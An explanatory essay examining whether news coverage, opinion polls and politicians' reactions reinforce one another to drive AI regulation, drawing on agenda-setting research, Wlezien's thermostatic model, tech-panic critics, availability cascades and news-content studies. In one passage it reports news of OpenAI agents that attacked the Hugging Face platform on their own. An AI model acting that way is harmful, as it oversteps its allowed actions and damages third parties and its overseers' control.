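# How news coverage, opinion polls and politicians' responses shape government action on AI risk

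## The claim and the steps it joins

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of news coverage, opinion polling and legislation after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The first stories were about copyright and cheating by students. By the spring of 2023, newspapers were also carrying warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Pollsters, who had occasionally asked about AI for years, asked about it much more often, and legislators held hearings and drafted bills. People disagree about how much each of these developments caused the next, and the answer affects how much weight a government should give to a poll that finds the public alarmed.

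Critics of AI regulation describe a loop in which the press reports that AI is dangerous, readers become alarmed, polls record the alarm, politicians cite the polls, and law follows. The hearings and bills then give the press more to report. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) describes a "self-reinforcing cycle". Critics use "technopanic" to mean intense alarm about a new technology that exceeds the evidence of harm. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng puts surveys first. He says organisations use them to find out which messages turn people against AI, and lobbyists and politicians then spread the messages that worked.

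The loop has five links, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a study of newspaper headlines cannot show that a senator looked at a poll.

| Link | What one would have to observe | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage to opinion | Concern rises after coverage does, and rises most among the people who saw the coverage | A real event moves press and public at the same time |
| Opinion to poll result | People hold a view before the interviewer asks, and several fair wordings bring out much the same view | The wording of the question creates the answer |
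| Poll result to politician | Politicians learn of a result and then change what they say or how they vote | Politicians take a position first, lead their voters towards it, and quote whichever poll agrees |
| Politician to law | Laws pass or fail in step with public opinion, even where organised interests want the opposite | Lobbyists or expert advisers settle the matter without the public |
| Political action back to coverage | Hearings and bills bring new alarming stories, and concern rises again | Reporters are following the next product or accident, and would have written the stories anyway |

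A real event can produce every step of the loop without one step causing the next. If an AI system causes a serious accident, reporters cover it, the public worries and a committee calls a hearing, perhaps all within a week. Because they happen in that order, the coverage will seem to have caused the worry and the worry to have caused the hearing, though the accident may have caused all three directly.

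### Coverage and opinion

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important, rather than on their opinions about those issues. If a month of daily newspaper stories about AI voice fraud led more people to name it as a problem for the government, that would be agenda-setting, even if nobody had changed their mind about the right penalty.

McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, none of them fully committed to a candidate, to name the key issues regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and television networks covered each issue. The voters' priorities closely matched the media's, with a correlation of 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor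 ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters who leaned towards one candidate had simply absorbed the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to their side's news.

The study covered one town and a handful of issues, and McCombs and Shaw say that the correlations do not prove influence. They do argue against two other explanations. The first is that voters and journalists were responding to the same events. McCombs and Shaw reply that voters had hardly any way to observe a national campaign except through the news, since few people take part in one or ever see a candidate. The second is that editors were giving readers what already interested them. They reply that journalists and audiences usually differ about what is news, and that none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel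 Hill.

Their reply about common events applies only partly to AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that people now knowingly use AI tools on a large scale. An office worker whose employer has just brought in a chatbot has a reason to worry about her job whether or not she reads the news. Nobody has comparable experience of extinction risk, so the argument from 1968 looks stronger there. News coverage may well shape opinion about some AI risks and hardly affect opinion about others.

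A framing effect is a change in people's stated opinions caused by emphasising a different aspect of an issue while keeping the facts the same. Suppose researchers give two groups the same full description of a hospital's AI system, but tell one group that it shortens the wait for a diagnosis and the other that it takes over part of the doctor's judgement. Any difference in the groups' support for the system is a framing effect. Agenda-setting, by contrast, concerns whether people think about hospital AI at all.

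News outlets differ in which AI risks they emphasise. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined coverage in six countries and found that right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones gave it to socioeconomic and environmental harm. They also found politicised language in the reporting. These findings don't show whether the coverage changed readers' opinions. They do complicate the critics' picture of a press with one message, because readers alarmed about criminals may want quite different laws from readers alarmed about power consumption.

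### Why a majority may exert no pressure

Most published poll results, even accurate ones, show only the direction of opinion, which is the side a person takes. They leave out intensity, which is how strongly she holds the view, and salience, which is how much the issue matters to her compared with other issues, for instance when she decides how to vote.

Suppose a legislator has 1,000 voters, of whom 700 favour compulsory safety tests for AI systems and 300 oppose them. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, the legislator would gain 14 votes and lose 30 by backing the tests. A poll that everyone answered honestly would show 70% support, but the legislator would still have an electoral reason to vote no. Someone can strongly favour the tests and still choose a candidate based on the price of food.

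Standard survey formats hide this. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995), a study of American opinion on government spending, used a question that asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. Between 25% and 50% of respondents chose the middle answer, depending on the programme and the year. The data don't distinguish those who were close to wanting more from those who were close to wanting less.

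AI surveys have a similar gap. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues use, 88% of questions dealt with what people know or believe about AI, 7% with behaviour and 4% with emotion. They caution that people's stated attitudes don't clearly show whether those attitudes will affect their political behaviour. Summaries can also mislead about the direction of opinion. They give the example of a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were about equal. A summary that reported only the first two figures could make the public seem mostly pessimistic.

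If McCombs and Shaw are right, news coverage mainly affects how important people think an issue is. The critics' loop therefore depends on AI overtaking other issues in importance to voters, or on politicians believing that it has, and not just on a larger share of people calling AI dangerous.

### Politicians, cues and law

The loop is usually drawn with opinion flowing from the public to politicians, but it can also flow from politicians to the public. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, expert or party that people use to decide what to think about an unfamiliar issue. For example, a voter who has never considered whether governments should license large AI models might hear a senator from her own party denounce the idea, and tell a pollster the next week that she opposes it. Her answer repeats the senator's opinion, but if he later cites the poll, he will seem to be responding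 to the public.

Wlezien notes that people are more likely to take cues from party leaders when information about a policy is scarce or the subject matters little to them. Much AI legislation fits that description. Timing can be used to test for this, because if people are taking cues, supporters of different parties should diverge in their views after their leaders take sides, and little before.

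Policy responsiveness is the degree to which government action follows changes in public opinion. If support for labels on AI-generated video rose by ten points and a legislature then required them partly because of that rise, that would be a small instance of responsiveness. A law that agrees with a long-standing majority may have passed for other reasons, so Wlezien (1996), in *Dynamics of Representation*, asks whether policymakers respond as preferences change over time. Wlezien and Soroka describe a large and growing body of research that finds a correspondence between opinion and policy, though almost all of it is about the United States.

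Correspondence between public opinion and policy does not show who was responsible for the policy. A company may lobby for a rule that the public also likes, or a scientific adviser may persuade a minister of something that a poll would have recommended anyway. The informative cases are those in which the public and organised interests want opposite things. What counts as action also matters. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues rightly cite nearly 600 AI bills in American states by April 2024 as a sign that politicians were paying attention, but introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills in American legislatures never become law. Bill counts are therefore better evidence of the link from polls to politicians than of the link from politicians to law.

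### A loop that may damp itself

The critics expect government action to feed further alarm. Under Wlezien's thermostatic model, however, the public's demand for more policy should fall once the government supplies some, just as a thermostat turns off the heat once a room has reached the chosen temperature.

Wlezien writes the public's preferred level of policy as P\*, the actual level as P, and the demand for more as R, the difference between them. Changes over time then follow

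ΔR = ΔP\* − ΔP

If the public wants AI law to be at 7 on a scale of strictness and the law stands at 3, the demand for stricter law is 4. If the government then moves the law to 6, that demand drops to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the law should be. A pollster who asks only whether there should be more regulation would see support fall and might report that the public had lost interest in the risks.

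Wlezien tested the model on American budgets from 1977 to 1991. He measured demand for spending as the percentage of people who said the government was spending too little minus the percentage who said too much, and compared it with the money Congress had appropriated. When defence appropriations rose by 1%, demand for defence spending fell by about 2.7 points. For a group of five social programmes, the fall was about 0.18 points. People reacted to the appropriations and showed no separate reaction to the later spending. If AI followed the same pattern, passing a law could reduce demand for regulation before any regulator had enforced it.

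The preferred level can also change. In Wlezien's data, Americans wanted more defence spending as their dislike of the Soviet Union grew. An AI accident could have a similar effect, and demand would keep rising as long as the preferred level outpaced changes in the law.

The critics' claim can be put in the same terms. Suppose each unit of new policy generates hearings and headlines that raise the preferred level by k units. Demand then changes by (k − 1)ΔP. If k is greater than 1, every law increases the public's demand for further law, which is the reinforcing loop. If k is less than 1, the law satisfies more demand than the publicity creates. Wlezien's negative estimates for defence and social spending fit the second case, and he points out that any positive feedback would have made his result harder to find.

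News coverage plays a part in both accounts. In the Niskanen Center's interview *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), the political scientists Stuart Soroka and Wlezien report that television and newspapers give a good signal of where national policy is heading, and that public opinion as a whole moves in the opposite direction. A front-page story about a new AI law might frighten readers, but they also learn from it that the government has acted.

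It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. The model depends on policy being clear and mattering to the public, and Wlezien found that it worked less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration. AI law has no annual figure like a defence appropriation. As of January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no survey that tracked American attitudes to AI over the long term.

Some critics expect the alarm to fade for another reason. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) agree that policymakers lend weight to fears by repeating them in hearings, speeches and draft laws, and that journalists then join in. But they argue that the fears peak and decline as people become familiar with the technology, whether or not anyone legislates, and they advise governments to wait. If concern fell after new laws passed, and only in places that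 had passed them, that would favour the thermostat. Grady and Castro would expect concern to fall among people who have got used to AI, even in places with no AI law. The best evidence for the reinforcing loop would be a lasting rise in concern after each new law, with no fresh accident to explain it.

### Who commissions the polls

Polls on AI come from organisations with different reasons for asking. University researchers run many of them, including 174 of the 189 public-opinion surveys in the database that Dreksler and colleagues use, which stops at 2023. News organisations pay for others, sometimes with a research partner, as the Associated Press does with the institute NORC. Pollsters such as YouGov and Ipsos publish their own, as do government statisticians, think tanks and consultancies such as Deloitte. Polls also come from advocacy groups and AI companies, which have the most direct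 interest in what legislators believe the public wants.

A commissioned poll here means one that an organisation with a stake in the answer has paid for and usually worded. Its result may be sound, but readers have more reason to check the exact question and the full table of answers before relying on the headline figure. Dreksler and colleagues recommend doing this with any survey.

Academic studies can also have poor samples. Of 112 studies in the same database, 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments to make them resemble the population. Only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

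Dreksler and colleagues note that some firms and political pollsters generally keep their poll findings private. An organisation can therefore withhold a result it dislikes, and a politician may be acting on figures that researchers cannot check.

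## What critics say drives the loop, and how others reply

Critics who think alarm is driving AI regulation disagree about where the alarm starts. Some blame campaigners, others blame editors, and others blame the AI companies. They also disagree widely about the role of opinion polls.

### The tech panic cycle

Grady and Castro, writing in May 2023 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, divide the public's fear of a new technology into four stages. In "trusting beginnings", few people outside the field know the technology, and fear is low. Fear climbs during "rising panic", when politicians repeat the warnings, established industries campaign against the technology and journalists compete to print the most outlandish claim. After peaking, fear falls during "deflating fears", as people use the technology and notice that the predicted harms haven't arrived, though scandals still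 set off "micropanics". In the last stage, "moving on", the technology is ordinary and the alarmists have turned to a newer one.

Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, in the rising-panic stage. The signs of panic they cited included a ban on ChatGPT by Italy's data protection authority and late amendments to the European Union's AI Act. They recommended pausing lawmaking until the final stage.

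Grady and Castro's evidence is the history of printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for murders and suicides, and a generation earlier they had blamed cheap novels. These cases show that people have often feared things that proved mostly harmless. But Grady and Castro chose technologies that hardly anyone now regrets, and left out asbestos, which people came to fear more with experience.

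The history also doesn't show that familiarity alone ends a panic. Grady and Castro say governments were unlikely to do much to restrict the older technologies, yet they describe heavy regulation of film. The British Board of Film Censors went from two rules in 1913 to seven by 1926. Fear of the cinema declined after that, perhaps because audiences had got used to films, or because they knew censors were checking them.

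Recorded music raises a similar problem. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, banned its members from making records. A poll found that 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the union. An organised interest was alarmed and the public was not, which is the reverse of the critics' loop. The union later dropped the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro accept that some past risks were real and that societies and markets often adapted to reduce them. If laws were part of that adaptation, a government that waited for a fear to fade would be withholding something that helped earlier fears fade.

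In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben argues that worries about new technologies follow a repeating cycle. A new technology spreads and people worry about it, often on behalf of children. Politicians come under pressure to respond and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they carried over little theory from their work on the previous technology. Before they have good evidence, a newer technology attracts the worry and the cycle starts again. On this view, public concern can fade before anyone finds out whether it was justified, so a drop in worry about AI would not prove that the worry had been wrong.

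### Who gains from alarm

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues put more weight on the press's incentives. They report that an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth, which warned of "God-like AI", was the most-read story in the *Financial Times* on the day it appeared. A *Guardian* editor said that the newspaper's article on worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its article on best cases. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also point to falling advertising revenue and smaller newsrooms, which leave reporters less time for careful work.

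Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, asked AI reporters about this for Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Matthew Hutson of the *New Yorker* told her that people generally pay more attention to threats than to good news. Ryan Heath, then at the news site Axios, said reporters see it as their job to hold powerful people to account, and they can't do that by congratulating a company on its product. That motive would produce negative stories even at a newspaper with no money worries. The readership figures come from a few articles and show what people clicked on, not whether the articles made them more afraid.

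The primer by Weiss-Blatt and colleagues sorts the people who spread alarm into two groups. Those in "panic-as-a-business" say AI will wipe out humanity and all resources should go towards preventing it. Those in "AI panic marketing" say they are building something immensely powerful and should be admired for taming it. As an example of the second, the primer cites a *New York Times* profile of the AI company Anthropic that described employees' fears of doom and appeared on the day the company launched a new chatbot. Similarly, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that companies and commentators have learned that frightening stories bring them an audience. He warns that the resulting fear can lead to bad policy.

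Many scholars of AI ethics, who study harms such as biased decisions and the exploitation of workers, agree about the marketing. The primer quotes two of them, Rumman Chowdhury and Emily Bender. Bender suspected that the warnings of extinction made the companies' products look more powerful than they were and distracted people from harm that was already happening. The European campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes the same complaint in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. It considers opportunism more likely than a secret agreement among company heads, and suggests that politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

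These scholars and campaigners give little support to the primer's case against regulation. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that talk of extinction will produce too much law, while AlgorithmWatch fears that it produces too little. AlgorithmWatch cites a politician who praised voluntary rules designed by American AI companies and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. If AlgorithmWatch is right, more alarm about extinction could come with weaker rules on discrimination or surveillance, so anyone testing the loop would have to record which laws passed, not just how many.

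A company's profit motive does not show that its warning is false. Makers of smoke alarms, for example, profit from describing a real danger.

### Where the polls come in

None of these critics describes the whole loop, so readers have to piece it together from several texts. The critics offer the least support for the claim that polls influence politicians.

Grady and Castro cite no poll about AI. In their account, policymakers already listen to alarmists and pick up their fears directly. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues do say that politicians feel more pressure to act as panic fills the media. But they present polls afterwards, in a separate section on how alarm affects the public, and give no example of a legislator who changed position because of a poll. In one of their clearest cases of influence, which did not involve the public, the British government appointed Hogarth to lead its new AI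 taskforce two months after his essay appeared.

The clearest link between polls and politics comes from a column in *Fortune*. After a poll found that most Americans saw AI as a threat to civilisation, Meyer (2023) wrote that such a majority made the subject "highly political by definition". He doubted that this would help anyone choose rules based on facts. But he inferred the political pressure from the poll and didn't name a politician who had felt it.

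One reply is that legislatures exist to respond to voters. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues largely accept this, saying that public pressure isn't bad in itself and that politicians should listen to the people who elected them. They object to acting at the peak of a fear, and their examples are the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and the surveillance powers that followed the attacks of September 2001. So the disagreement is mainly about whether the public's beliefs about AI are reasonable, and someone who thinks the risks are large will see a law these critics oppose as democracy working properly.

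Other critics say the process starts with surveys. In a series of posts called "The AI Panic Campaign", Weiss-Blatt described groups that test messages on the public. According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory used surveys to learn which stories best persuaded people that AI would cause human extinction, and adjusted the wording for different ages, sexes and political loyalties. Such surveys measure how people react to a sentence, to help write the next article or advertisement, and legislators may never see the results.

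Ng makes a similar charge in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, relying on a large message study by a British group. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but distrusts organisations that promote whichever concern works at the moment. To warn of the consequences, he points to nuclear power. He argues that oil companies spent years spreading fear of it, and that the resulting limits on nuclear plants led to millions of deaths from air pollution. In the same letter, he supports federal preemption, which would stop American states from limiting AI development through their own laws.

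Campaigners do test messages, and some publish the results. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people with the stated aim of mobilising the public, and favoured nearer harms such as lost jobs over extinction. This confirms part of Ng's account but doesn't show bad faith, because a group that worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly lead with jobs. Ng's complaint would be stronger against a group that campaigned on a harm it privately thought trivial.

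Message testing also creates a difficulty for the critics. Ng says the extinction argument has largely failed with the public, but according to Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, extinction dominated the alarming coverage of 2023. If both are right, a lot of frightening coverage produced relatively little public pressure, and the loop's first link, from coverage to public pressure, is weaker than the critics suggest.

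Advocates of regulation bring polls to politicians more visibly than anyone else. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, has published a list of poll results to support its claim that Americans are demanding stronger AI regulation. In one, a Fox News poll from December 2025, 80% of voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI. Another comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and found that 73% of Americans supported slow and heavily regulated development. Only the second of these is a commissioned poll, but the two look alike on the list.

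Surveys of experts can also cause alarm. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, a critic complains that the presenters of a widely watched talk on AI cited one such survey three times to frighten their audience. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers a dispute over a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. Some researchers suspected that its questions about extinction reflected the views of its funders, who included supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and time to do the most good. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers worry about extinction, and that at least one survey should ask them. Whoever is right, a result like this can act as an elite cue, and a later public poll may partly reflect it.

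### Availability cascades

People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it to explain how a whole society can become convinced of a risk. They called the process an availability cascade.

Suppose a father tells a local reporter that an AI companion app harmed his son. Other parents read the story and have a vivid example in mind. Those who know nothing about the app take the first parents' concern as evidence and express concern themselves. Some parents have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem careless about children. As more people speak up, the danger becomes easier to recall and harder to question, and the town council sees what looks like agreement. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneur"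 for someone who works to start or sustain such a process. Here, that could be a campaigner who finds similar families and introduces them to reporters, or a rival company that wants the app banned.

Copying other people can be sensible for each person and still mislead the group. Suppose each parent has looked at the app briefly and formed a first impression, and such impressions are right 60% of the time. The first two parents both say it is harmful. The third privately thought it was safe, but she is outnumbered two to one, so she reasonably defers to them. The fourth knows the third would have agreed whatever she thought, so he is in the same position and defers as well. A hundred parents could agree based on only two impressions. If the app is actually safe, the chance that the first two are both wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

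Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied the theory to an episode from September 2026. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post with a similar warning drew 6.1 million views when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Since the argument had hardly changed, Lichtenberg looked for other causes. One possibility was a cascade, which can begin when enough people happen to see an early post, perhaps because an algorithm promoted it or a few large accounts shared it.

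Lichtenberg also offered an explanation that depends less on chance, which is that people who already resented the industry may have been more willing to listen to claims that it was dangerous. In February and March 2026, several polling organisations had found that American opinion on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, was shifting from an even split to majority opposition. He thinks both explanations could be true, since a receptive audience makes a cascade easier to start.

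Lichtenberg points out that the cascade theory doesn't imply that the original claim is false. A true warning can spread in the same way, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against what he said. Critics of the alarm sometimes overlook this. They also tend to apply the theory only to fear of AI, though repetition could equally convince people that any regulation will hand the technology to China.

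Coxon's resignation differed from the earlier ones in other ways too. Senior researchers at Anthropic publicly supported his account. The newsletter *Obsolete* notes that his post also followed weeks of news about OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, so a real event had already drawn attention to the subject. In response to claims that someone had manufactured the reaction, *Obsolete* argued that if a fake grassroots campaign could win 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. That is a fair answer to a charge of conspiracy, but it doesn't rule out a cascade, which needs no organiser.

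The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, instead complained that the *Wall Street Journal* had waited until the tenth paragraph of its report to mention that Coxon was new at the company. Readers who missed that had less information for deciding how far to trust him, and people with less information are the most likely to rely on everyone else's reaction.

### Money on both sides

Weiss-Blatt argues that the movement against AI risk is less spontaneous than it looks. In *2024*, her review of the year for Techdirt, she estimates that effective altruists have put $1.6 billion into groups concerned with existential risk from AI. About $780 million of this came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and another $665 million was a cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute. The total is a poor measure of spending on persuasion because it includes grants for global catastrophic risks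 in general and doesn't separate technical research from publicity.

The persuasion is easier to see in smaller sums. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, for experienced online creators. During the fellowship, 60% of their content had to be about AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or the risk of catastrophe.

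According to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, technology investors and executives have also committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes AI regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The Center for AI Safety has a stake in the dispute, since it organised the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

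In her article for Freethink, Weiss-Blatt advises reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. Readers can ask the same about the critics. Her co-authors on the primer include Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, and Barkley, who directs public policy at the Abundance Institute, which published the primer. The primer lists the funders of the two organisations behind the 2023 open letters, but not those of R Street or the Abundance Institute. Grady and Castro report that Open Philanthropy gave nearly $15 million to a nonprofit set up by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk, but they do not name their own think tank's funders. Ng published his letter through DeepLearning.AI, the education company he founded, which benefits when more people want to work with AI.

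This helps explain why the public hears so much from both sides of the debate about AI, though it doesn't settle which side is right. It also weakens the view that the press frightens people and nobody responds.

### Predictions that surveys can test

The critics' most useful prediction is that familiarity reduces fear, but it would be easy to test badly. If regular chatbot users worry less than non-users, that may only be because people who disliked AI never signed up. A better test would follow the same people from before they started using AI until well afterwards, and see whether their worry fell.

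Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggests that the pattern may reverse among those who know AI best. It reports that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of its builders and obsessive users fear that it could destroy humanity. This is the journalists' impression, not a survey finding, and AI builders are an unusual group. Still, the cycle Grady and Castro describe gives no reason to expect the people most familiar with AI to be among the most afraid.

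Familiarity may also teach people about some risks and not others. A teacher who has used a chatbot for a year knows how often it makes mistakes and how pupils cheat with it, but has learned much less about whether a future system could escape human control. AI companies also keep releasing systems with new abilities, whereas printed books stayed the same after people got used to them. The prediction therefore looks more plausible for everyday harms than for extinction, and answers to a survey question about "concern" alone would combine the two.

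The cycle's other weakness is that it has no timetable. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt at the end of 2024 that the panic had peaked and fallen. Her evidence was that European officials had expressed regret about the AI Act, that California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and that the incoming American administration seemed less interested in warnings of doom. She cited no poll showing that the public had calmed down. If alarm rises again, a defender of the cycle can call it a micropanic or say that the peak had not yet come. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how far concern should fall and by when.

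If public concern is a cascade, in which many people express worry mainly to fit in, they should report less worry in an anonymous online survey than to an interviewer. Their stated concern could also drop quickly once a few respected people voiced doubts. If people are mostly responding to events, concern should rise after accidents and attacks, and change little when someone repeats a familiar warning.

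## Studies of news coverage and its effect on audiences

Critics say that news coverage concentrates on extreme dangers and frightens the people who follow it. Researchers can check the first claim by counting how often articles mention such dangers, and the second by measuring how audiences' views change. Few studies have done both. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% of them relied on surveys, and only about eight (3.2%) analysed news coverage.

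### How much coverage concerns extinction

According to *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative industries, coverage often omits practical problems such as privacy and copyright and focuses on existential threats. The paper counts the death of art and catastrophic unemployment among these threats, along with human extinction. This definition is so broad that a story about redundancies at an animation studio could count as coverage of an existential threat.

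Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted existential risks separately from economic and cultural ones. They searched for English-language news articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, and managed to download 42,853 of them from national outlets in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the 16,312 articles that described an actual or possible harm and to summarise each harm in a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

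| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images made without consent, violent material |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
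| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article could describe several kinds of harm. The existential category also includes wars that begin when people lose control of an AI system, so extinction alone accounts for less than 7.2%. The shares are based only on articles that described a harm. The existential group contains about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles the researchers downloaded.

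GPT-4o made many sorting errors, scoring 0.60 overall on a measure that penalises both missed and false cases, where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases they had found by hand. Even if it missed 30% of the existential cases and wrongly counted none, the true share would be only about 10%.

The choice of articles is a bigger problem, because the researchers could download only about a quarter of those they wanted, partly because of paywalls. Their method also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item that few people read. And an average over 34 months could hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction did dominate. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues may therefore be right about the most prominent stories of that year, but their claim looks wrong about AI coverage in general, at least up to October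 2024.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. The share of articles mentioning it was 6.7% in North America and 9.0% in both Europe and the Middle East.

The same researchers' six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used different categories and did not count extinction separately. It included extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers chatbots that are merely unreliable. That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, compared with 37.3% for socioeconomic and environmental harm. Within it, Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets wrote about how easily users could get round ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about mass harm and extinction. Extinction was a minor theme in both studies, but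 their articles came from the same database and the same months, so the second study adds little independent support.

The six-country study also shows that a single category can cover different concerns. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones, but the right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Readers of both might tell a pollster that they worry about biased AI, and a legislator who acted on that result would satisfy only some of them.

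*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that AI coverage in three leading American daily newspapers was cautious in tone and paid more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive in articles where the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Earlier coverage may have been more favourable. A review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that most of the studies reported favourable and largely economic coverage of AI.

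Coverage can still be alarming without mentioning extinction. A study publicised by Bar-Ilan University found that news about ChatGPT from around the world mixed wonder and worry on most subjects but took an apocalyptic tone on politics. The stories included warnings that the chatbot could manipulate elections and spread unstoppable disinformation. If news coverage does frighten people, the effect is more likely to appear in fears of this kind than in fear of extinction, because people see more stories about such harms.

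### Why people who follow the news worry more

*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reports an August 2023 survey of 1,000 American adults. Of those surveyed, 44.6% were very concerned and 38.8% somewhat concerned that AI could be used to spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election.

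People who came across AI news more often were more likely to be concerned. The survey measured how often people saw such news on a seven-step scale from "never" to "several times an hour", and each step up multiplied the odds of concern by 1.28. If people at one step had an 80% chance of being concerned, similar people one step up would have a chance of about 84%.

About half of the respondents got AI news from television, and their odds of concern were 1.47 times those of people who did not. Television was the only one of seven sources with a statistically significant link to concern. The estimate for print was almost as large (0.36 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.38 for television) but less certain, so the survey gives little reason to think that television is more frightening than newspapers. The link between television and concern was strongest among people aged 65 and over.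 Yan and colleagues did not examine what the programmes had said about AI.

About a third of the respondents had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT, and they were no less concerned than the rest. This is some evidence against Grady and Castro's prediction about familiarity, though a single survey is not a proper test of it.

The link between following AI news and worrying about AI is weak evidence that the news causes the worry, because worried people may look for news. Suppose that the news changes nobody's mind, and that in a group of 100 people, 30 of the 50 who are worried about AI follow AI news, but only 20 of the 50 who aren't worried do. A poll of the group would still find that 60% of the people who follow the news are worried, compared with 40% of those who don't.

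A third factor may also cause both the viewing and the worry. For example, retired people may watch more television and be warier of new technology. Yan and colleagues controlled for age, education and work in science or technology, but no survey can control for every difference between people who follow the news and people who don't.

Other studies find the opposite relationship. In *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (2026), people who used social media more had more positive opinions of AI, as did people who used liberal news media more. That study covered opinions of AI in general, while the *Misinformation Review* survey covered views on one specific danger. A person could like AI and still fear fake videos at election time.

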